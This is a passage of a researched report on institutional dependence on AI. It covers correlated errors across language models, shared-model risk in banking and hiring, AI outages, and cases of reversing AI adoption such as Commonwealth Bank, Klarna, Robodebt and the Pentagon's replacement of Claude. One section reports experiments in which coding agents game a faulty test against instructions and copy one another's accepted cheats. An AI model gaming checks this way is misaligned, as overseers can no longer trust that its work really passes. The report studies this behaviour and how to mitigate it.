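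The overlap was longer than a rough calculation predicts for independent outages, which is some reason to suspect a shared cause. IsDown's *ai systems status report january 2026* (2026) counts about 88.8 hours of incidents at Anthropic that month and 44.8 at OpenAI. If the two companies' incidents were independent, they would overlap for about 5.3 of the month's 744 hours (88.8 × 44.8/744). At those rates, a Grok outage of three and a half hours would overlap with incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI for a minute and a half on average. If all the incidents fell in the third of the week when most Americans are at work, the average would rise to about 14 minutes, which is still too short. But the real overlap was a single event that drew attention because it was striking, and outages come in long blocks, so the overlap on any one morning could be far from the average.

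The same figures suggest that a second supplier is well worth having. An office that could switch instantly between Claude and ChatGPT would have had trouble for about 5 hours in January, compared with 89 hours if it relied on Claude alone. Even if a common cause stopped both for another 93 minutes every month, the total would be only about 7 hours. These numbers overstate the disruption whether the office has one supplier or two, because most incidents were minor and many users would hardly have noticed them.

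An outage like the one in September would be a nuisance for the benefits office. Three and a half hours without AI in an eight-hour day would leave about 330 claims waiting, and the restored system would clear them in little more than an hour. Short outages at AI companies matter more to institutions whose work can't wait, such as an ambulance service that uses AI to assign its crews.

### Six outages in six days

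*Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) collects the accounts of six large organisations that had serious outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. None reported an attack, and none of the causes they gave involved AI.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A bug introduced in July on its network gateway servers | Email, Teams and other services failed for nearly 24 hours, affecting users in 74 countries and territories |
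| 13 November | Workday, which runs payroll and personnel software | An unintended connection between its disaster-recovery system and its live databases | More than 10,000 companies affected |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A telecommunications failure in which routers became overloaded with data | A nationwide ground stop, with 12,462 flights cancelled that day |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A companywide technology fault | Delayed departures, because pilots couldn't get final aircraft weights |
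| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware systems | Customers couldn't log in or move money for much of the day |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | iCloud, Apple Pay, the App Store and other services disrupted |

These outages show how much harm connectedness can do. Microsoft's safeguards for keeping a regional fault within its region failed, and the fault spread worldwide. At Workday, the system meant to provide redundancy brought down the live one because the two were connected when they should have been separate. Chase's bug also affected customers of other banks who were trying to exchange money with Chase.

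These outages do not directly support the claim that AI makes failures spread. Kerravala finds no link between them, and their causes range from a dormant bug to decades-old air traffic equipment. Similar failures happened long before companies used language models. Attributing such a cluster to AI would require evidence that AI made these faults more likely or harder to contain.

Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, suggests how AI adoption might have contributed to the November outages. Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, argues that boards have spent 18 months pushing their technology teams to adopt AI, which rewarded speed over stability. On this account, maintenance was neglected because nobody gets credit for preventing an outage. The outages began with routine work, including a disaster-recovery test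 at Workday and a router installation at the aviation agency that stopped departures for four hours. Goldstein also cites a KPMG survey of US technology leaders in which 40% reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in basic IT systems, and 62% said pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced trade-offs in areas including security.

The argument is plausible, but its main weakness is that Goldstein does not show that any of the six organisations moved money or staff from maintenance to AI. The 62% figure concerns pressure to work quickly and cheaply, which managers applied long before they adopted AI. A better test would track maintenance hours and outages at several hundred companies over a few years, to see whether those that adopted AI fastest cut maintenance more and then had more outages.

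Goldstein is more convincing about security updates. AI now finds software flaws so quickly that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 in November. Goldstein used to wait before installing an update to see whether it broke anything at other organisations, but attackers now exploit some flaws within days, so waiting has become dangerous. AI may therefore cause more outages, because companies must install updates before they can test them properly, even as it helps remove flaws that criminals would have used.

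### When everyone uses the best algorithm

Shared models can do harm without any outage. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that decisions can get worse when everybody adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces and no shock occurs.

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. The firms' staff make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list.

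Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. Suppose also that ranking errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair it puts in the wrong order. A firm's average hire is then worth the following.

| | Rival uses staff | Rival uses algorithm |
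|---|---|---|
| Firm uses staff | 2.242 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets a hire of quality 2.236, lower than the 2.242 it would get if the algorithm didn't exist.

This happens because the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm underrates someone, it does so for both firms. A firm with its own list ranks the remaining candidates independently, and may put first someone the algorithm placed last. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the result holds for any way of ranking that meets two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice on either list must be worth more on average than the second choice on that list. Second, a firm must do better when the rival picking first is less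 accurate.

The loss in this example is only about 0.3%, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than the staff. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit on how much welfare a similar hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there. The model shows that a tool's accuracy for one user may not predict how well it works when everybody uses it, but it gives little reason to expect a disaster.

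### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Institutions can avoid sharing a single algorithm by buying from different suppliers, but that helps less if the suppliers' models fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models.

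Comparing the models with random choice makes their agreement look more unusual than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often share those mistakes too. But the agreement has practical consequences. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none.

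Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job. In a fuller simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, the firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best when they used recent models from several companies, which were accurate enough to make up for having more correlated errors than a random selection of models. Applicants who found jobs were better off when every firm used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

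Correlated errors matter a great deal when one AI system checks another. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their combined judgement is worth about

*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items out of about 1,000, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Copies of a single model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten forecasting agents that used the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and their market was right slightly less often than one agent working alone.

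Choosing models from different families, or product lines, helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

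One of the tests read the models' judgements from their internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Suppose the benefits office's AI system wrongly approves 10% of invalid claims, and the office adds a second system to check it.

| Second system | Invalid claims that both approve |
|---|---|
| Equally accurate, errors independent | 1.0% |
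| Equally accurate, same family | 4.2% |
| Equally accurate, different family | 3.3% |
| Half as many errors, same family | 2.9% |

In this example, a more accurate checker helps more than one from a different family. In the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, using a different family had little or no benefit. In one test, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. In another, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%.

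Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could therefore have been right on more than 94.8% of the problems. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, and a few such errors would change the result considerably.

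Other studies found more independence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that a group of eight models made very similar errors across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by stronger models had failures less similar to those of other models' programs, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found for multiple-choice questions. Repeated attempts by the same model still tended to fail on the same inputs. An institution that wants an independent backup therefore has to test particular models on its own work.

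Some of the more alarming figures also come from a flawed measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so if two forecasters answered 50% every time, their errors would be identical and therefore perfectly correlated. Part of the reported correlation therefore comes from the questions being hard and isn't evidence that the models think alike.

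### Agents that copy one another's cheating

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, increasingly work in teams and build on one another's output. A failure can then start with one agent and spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade them to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

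When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

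On its own, that last comparison doesn't prove that agents copy cheats. If some problems are easier to cheat on, agents working on them will cheat more often and have more cheating neighbours even without copying. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid gave agents the same cheat and changed only its label. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the label included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code still showed agents how to pass the test, and 34% of those who then saw the cheat copied it.

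Warnings helped most if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the system hadn't yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already accepted it. Suppose an agent in the benefits office skips an income check to save time, and the office's software marks the claim as complete. Other agents that consult completed claims might start skipping the check too, and a caseworker's warning a week later might not stop them. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before accepting any work, so that bad examples don't enter the shared record with the system's approval.

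It isn't clear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Cheating in the large networks didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Some models resisted completely, including Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a model that resists in one setting may not do so in another.

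### Banks that rely on the same model

Banks already watch one another's trades, owe one another money and buy technology from the same few firms. According to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), reports by the Financial Stability Board, the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements between 2023 and 2025 warned about opaque models, reliance on a few outside providers and AI systems that might act alike.

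The network of ten banks described earlier shows what a shared model could change. When the banks all lend to one another, a loss of 38 at one bank brings down only that bank, but losses of 38 each at two or more banks bring down all ten. Suppose each bank uses an AI model to decide whom to lend to, and each model has a 1% chance per year of a hidden flaw that costs every bank that uses it 38.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
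|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one bank fails in a year | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail in a year | 0.43% | 1% |
| Average number of failures a year | 0.13 | 0.10 |

With a shared model, banks fail less often on average, but the whole system is more than twice as likely to collapse. A regulator who counted only individual failures would see an improvement. If flaws were rarer, with a 0.1% chance per year, the shared model would make the system about 22 times as likely to collapse. But if each model had a 5% chance of a flaw, ten independent models would bring down the system more often than one shared model, because two of them would often fail in the same year.

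Simulations suggest that improving the models may not remove the danger. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced algorithmic traders with language models in a simulated market. More capable models acted more alike, so they could create more risk for the market even as each became better at its job. But real markets contain many traders who don't use language models and could profit by correcting a shared mistake.

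Evidence also suggests that AI traders follow the crowd less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes work by Hansen and Lee (2025), who repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. The models acted on their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Runs of traders copying one another accounted for at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. Less copying would reduce one kind of herding, but traders who ignore the crowd can still all make the same trade if they use the same model to read the same news.

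The same problem can arise inside a single firm. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment management system in which 21 AI agents each build a portfolio by a different method, then review one another's work. The paper warns that if all the agents use one language model, their errors could turn this apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several language models and adding conventional formulas that don't depend on any of them. The formulas are probably the better protection, because Gorbett and colleagues found that changing the model family achieves little.

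### Can AI stop failures from spreading?

AI could also help contain failures by catching faults early, making it easier to use several suppliers, and speeding up repairs. The best measurements so far concern the choice of models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, drew on the ecological idea that redundant parts help only if they respond differently to the same disturbance, as Holling's budworm-eating birds do. They collected ordinary chat responses from 38 models and estimated how much structure each pair shared by comparing how well a program compressed their responses together and separately. Pairs that shared less structure were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions.

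Tieman and Markou then used this measure to choose groups of five models that decided by majority vote. These groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. The gain is modest, but an office could get it easily because the method needs only samples of each model's writing. Tieman and Markou didn't test agents or any real institution's work.

AI can find faults too, though not yet reliably enough to replace other checks. Vaid's reviewer caught almost every cheat, but the cheats were all of one kind. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims that two models had both accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on data like its training data, but only about 0.65 on new kinds of data. The benefits office would most need help with new kinds of claims.

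Faster repair would be valuable in long outages, such as Microsoft's in November. A company could measure whether AI speeds up repair by comparing how long similar faults take to fix with and without it. The company would also need to check whether its repair tools depend on the system they are meant to fix. Microsoft's outage took down its AI assistant, Copilot, as well as Defender and Intune, which customers use to protect and manage their computers.

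## Whether firms and states can still reverse or replace their AI systems

Faster repair helps an institution only if somebody there can decide to make the change. In both kinds of rigidity trap, known faults remain because nobody can or will correct them, so the argument that AI creates such traps depends on whether institutions can still reverse or replace their AI systems. Useful questions for comparing cases are what failed, who noticed, how long the correction took, what made it possible and what the institution used instead. If an office returns to human caseworkers, it still has some fallback capacity, but switching to another AI system shows only that it could find a substitute.

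### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, told its union that it would cut 90 jobs. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, 45 of them were on the customer enquiries line, where an AI "voice bot" would replace the workers. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’* (2025) reports that the bank expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, and by 21 August the bank had conceded that the 45 jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the workers choose between staying and taking a payout, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job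 cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

The correction took about a month. It was easy because the bank could offer the workers their jobs back, and a union and a tribunal could press it to recheck its call figures. Those figures were questionable even before calls rose. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week come to about 330 hours of work, enough for nine full-time staff rather than 45. Either the calls were unusually long or the bank was also counting on other savings.

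Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the more famous example, but it reversed less than many retellings suggest. Gizmodo reports that its workforce fell from 3,800 to 2,000 by 2024, which its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, attributed to "natural attrition". The company said its AI assistant, launched in early 2024, handled two-thirds of customer service conversations within a month and did the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality".

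Klarna then began testing a group of remote workers who log in to take customers' questions, as Uber drivers do to take rides. But according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" Klarna was already paying through outsourcing. The company also told Fortune (2025) that, apart from hiring these freelance agents, it was still not replacing employees who left.

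Klarna kept thousands of outsourced agents answering customers, so it could change direction about 15 months after launching the assistant without rebuilding human customer service from nothing. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within weeks. Neither example therefore tests the harder case in Battu's model, in which people have lost the skill by the time an institution wants it back.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

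Governments have taken far longer to correct automated decisions. The two best-documented cases, from Australia and the Netherlands, are older and involved much simpler technology than today's AI. The Australian system applied a formula, and the Dutch one combined a harsh law with an early machine-learning model that scored claims for risk.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but tax records gave only yearly totals. From 2015 the government divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The government would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming, and bill her for money she had been entitled to.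 Officials had once treated mismatches between tax records and reported income as a reason to investigate, but under Robodebt she had to find her old payslips and prove the calculation wrong.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its *Report* (2023) that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. Many people complained after the government automated the scheme more fully in 2016. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that several of the debts had no legal basis. The government did not appeal or change the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish the decisions, they helped only the people who had brought the cases. It did not stop relying on averaged income alone until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In approving a settlement in 2021, the court put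 the unlawful debts at about A$1.73 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

The Dutch scandal concerned childcare benefit, which parents received in advance. For years the tax authority and the courts read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove she had paid her own €500 contribution might have to return all of it. The authority used a risk model to help choose which claims to inspect, and for part of that time the model counted lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

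The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of some 230 families in August 2017. A lawyer inside the tax authority had reached a similar conclusion months earlier, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), and the government resigned in January 2021. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and later assessments raised the number to around 40,000. Officials were still processing compensation claims in 2025.

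In both countries, the victims and at least a few officials knew at once that something was wrong. The averaging formula would also have been easy to remove. Correction took years because each family had to fight its own case, often without money for a lawyer, and because their trouble had little effect on the government until courts, journalists and members of parliament put the cases together.

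### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to remove Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from its own work on short notice. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The removal followed a dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave six months to agencies that had built it into their work, such as the Pentagon.

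Civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government's personnel office blocked it the same day and that the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department announced it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Agencies that could stop so quickly probably did not depend much on Claude, though the court had no reason to examine how well they worked without it.

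The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. Installing a different model is simple, according to a Scientific American source close to Palantir, the defence technology company that hosted Claude on the military's secure networks. The slow parts are getting security approval, reworking the software built around the model, and retraining people who have learned where it tends to go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving off Claude in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

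A memo of 5 March gave every part of the Pentagon 180 days, until 1 September, to stop using Anthropic's tools. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off them and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, a system that analyses intelligence data, had finished moving months earlier. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October, weeks after the deadline, that the Pentagon had stopped using the tools.

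The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. The California court suspended the orders in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. In a separate case, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined in April to pause the Pentagon's blacklisting (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). By then the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts and begun removing Claude. The appeals court upheld the blacklisting after a full review in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). None of these rulings stopped the switch away from Claude, because even the California court accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

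The Pentagon could switch because Anthropic had competitors with capable models. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. The Pentagon also had time to test the alternatives, since Anthropic could not alter or shut down the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's networks. Michael conceded that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the Pentagon now has more redundancy in its choice of models.

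Customers who rent a model over the internet may get no such notice. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company withdrew both for everyone. One of them, Claude Fable 5, became widely available again on 30 June, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The models were only days old, so few customers can have depended on them. If the small benefits office with one caseworker had lost its AI system for those 18 days, 1,260 claims would have piled up. The restored system could have cleared them in about 11 days without missing the 30-day deadline.

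It is harder to tell how well the Pentagon's replacements work. Michael said that people using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either, but he was defending his own policy and gave no figures for errors or cost. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on the Pentagon's AI portal, such as having no way to build agents, so the gap is little evidence about the new models themselves. Contractors had to change too. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten start-ups backed by one investor were replacing Claude for defence work within days. Trade associations told the California court of "workflows thrown into disarray".

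The Pentagon replaced AI with other AI, so we can't tell from the episode whether it has any fallback capacity. In August it added ChatGPT and Grok to its internal portal, which already had Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). One official now refuses to look at any product that staff have not run through AI at least once. The Pentagon also didn't break completely with Anthropic. By April, according to news reports that the California court cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model offered for defensive cybersecurity. The government could choose among suppliers, but it was reluctant to go without a model that had useful abilities others lacked.

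### Rewriting half a million lines in 11 days

Correcting a mistake involves noticing it, admitting it and repairing it. These cases spent very different amounts of time on each.

| Case | First clear warning | Decision to change | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Rising calls, July to August 2025 | August 2025 | Almost immediate |
| Klarna | Date unclear | May 2025 | Partial, starting with a small trial |
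| Robodebt | Legal advice, 2014 | November 2019 | Refunds from July 2020 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Internal advice and ombudsman's report, 2017 | 2019 | Compensation still under way in 2025 |
| Pentagon | Contract dispute, from late 2025 | February 2026 | About seven months |

AI has made one kind of repair, rewriting software, much cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript code, to a different programming language in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a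 whole team a year or two. Five engineers costing $200,000 a year each would have cost $1.5 million over 18 months.

These are successes that people chose to publish, and both come from companies with a commercial interest in AI coding tools. But they are large, finished programs and weaken a common argument about lock-in. Institutions often keep bad software for decades because replacing it costs too much and might fail. If a rewrite takes weeks, the benefits office can leave a supplier soon after it raises its prices.

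A rewrite of this kind is easier than most reforms because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. When the law changes, the benefits office has no old program to copy, and officials still have to decide what the new rules mean. There is also a risk that nobody at the office has read the new code closely. If the office needs AI to understand its software as well as to write it, a cheap rewrite may free the office from one supplier but make it more dependent on AI in general.

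The steps other than rewiring software also limit how much time AI can save in a replacement. Suppose the Pentagon's seven months had consisted of two months of rewiring software, then three of security approval, then two of retraining. Doing the rewiring ten times as fast would have cut the total to 5.2 months. AI could probably also shorten the security tests, but some of the delay comes from rules and signatures. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months".

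Cheaper software would have helped the victims of Robodebt and the Dutch tax authority even less, at least until their governments admitted fault. After that, AI might have helped a great deal. Officials have to read years of letters, bank statements and decisions to work out what each of 40,000 families lost, and AI could prepare those files for them to check. It might also have helped earlier by showing that thousands of complaints described the same error, though the Australian government had been told about that error before it sent out the first bill.

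### When AI-generated work outruns the people who check it

AI can slow correction by producing more work than people can check. The tools that help one engineer rewrite a program also let one author write a paper in a weekend, while the number of qualified readers stays about the same. As in the backlog model, unchecked work piles up until people change the rules, add capacity or let quality fall.

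arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, changed its rules. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years and reached 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October each submitter could post only two papers a month. The announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the cap a stopgap and said that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education (2026) reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

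One month is not enough to judge the cap. If submissions double every two years, they grow by about 2.9% a month, and at that rate October would have brought about 41,500. The actual figure was 1.5% higher, though October is often a busy month. The cap didn't cause a sharp fall, perhaps because most people never submitted three papers a month, and those who did can ask a co-author to submit the third. Still, arXiv noticed a problem, stated it publicly and tried something while the problem was growing, none of which happened with Robodebt.

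STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went further for its 2027 edition by limiting each author to five papers, making authors' names and submissions public, and requiring a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions.

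If each paper gets three reviews, the committee needs about 5,000 reviews, up from 2,400. Requiring a video moves some of the checking to the author, who must show that a person understands the result, and putting names on weak papers gives people a reason not to submit them. These rules might succeed even if submissions keep rising, provided that reviewers can now reject a bad paper in ten minutes. Success would show up in review times and in the number of published proofs that turn out to be wrong, but neither figure exists yet for the 2027 edition.

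Software maintainers can't cap the number of flaws they have to deal with. Refusing a report of a flaw found by AI doesn't remove the flaw, and an attacker with similar tools may find it too. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review by the security company VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been sent to maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix.

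Anthropic announced the Glasswing project in April. If the fixes had come at a steady rate of about 30 a month since then, fixing the remaining reported flaws at that rate would take more than 13 years, even with no new reports. That estimate is probably far too high. Many of the reports must be recent, some maintainers may have fixed flaws without anybody updating the ledger, and AI can help write the fixes. But someone who knows the program still has to check that each fix works and breaks nothing else. Microsoft, which fixed far more flaws in November alone, can pay people to do this, but much of the world's shared software depends on a few volunteers.

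The benefits office could face the same problem with appeals. Suppose it receives 10 appeals a day and staff can hear 12, but the number of appeals doubles when claimants start using AI to write them. Many of the new appeals may be justified, since people who once gave up can now make their case. The office can't limit each claimant to two appeals without taking away a legal right. It would need more staff or an AI system to sort the appeals, and a system with the same faults as the one that made the decisions may rank justified appeals last.

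### Which of these cases look like traps?

Commonwealth Bank and Klarna both changed course once they accepted that they had made a mistake, so neither was trapped. Commonwealth Bank would have become somewhat brittle if it had not reversed, because it was already short of staff in ordinary weeks. The Pentagon was brittle in early 2026, when it depended on one model for classified work, and it is less so now. The brittleness of shared software maintainers is more worrying, because they have no slack and more reports of faults arrive every month. They are willing and free to correct the faults, but they need money and people to do it. A trapped institution would instead need a change in who can make decisions.

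Robodebt and the Dutch scandal come closest to a trap that persists. Officials had reason to know about the faults but did not fix them, and the people who suffered had little power to put pressure on the state. But each trap covered one programme rather than a whole government, and neither lasted. Independent courts, a free press and members of parliament eventually made the faults politically damaging for ministers. The aftermath was mixed. The Dutch courts had already dropped the all-or-nothing rule when Mark Rutte, the prime minister, resigned over the scandal, but he won the election two months later and led the next government. Neither case fits the trap that ends in breakdown, because neither state came near to failing.

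AI could make a future Robodebt harder to correct. A tribunal member could explain the original error with a few lines of arithmetic, and anyone who understood it knew that thousands of other debts were wrong for the same reason. A language model that judged each claim separately might make thousands of mistakes that look unrelated. It would then be harder for a lawyer to show that they had a common cause, and officials could more easily describe each one as an isolated slip. But investigators could rerun the model on altered claims, for example by changing only the claimant's nationality, whereas they can't rerun a human caseworker's past decisions. This works only if the office keeps the old model and lets outsiders test it.

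These cases can't show how often institutions get stuck, because reversals are more likely to become public than failures to reverse. Suppose 100 institutions regret an AI system, and 20 of them reverse course while 80 can't. If journalists report half of the reversals and one in twenty of the other cases, they will publish ten stories about reversals and four about institutions that are stuck. A reader would conclude that about 70% of institutions that regret an AI system can reverse course, when the true figure is 20%. Journalists also rarely report faults that an office fixes within days, and many institutions have never reversed course because their AI systems work well.

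Commonwealth Bank's mistake became public because a union contested it. At a company without a union, the 45 workers might have left. Customers would have waited longer on the phone, the remaining staff would have worked more overtime, and there would have been no reversal to report.

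## How lost redundancy can be measured

News reports can't show how many institutions have lost the ability to work without AI, so managers and regulators have to measure redundancy themselves before anything fails.

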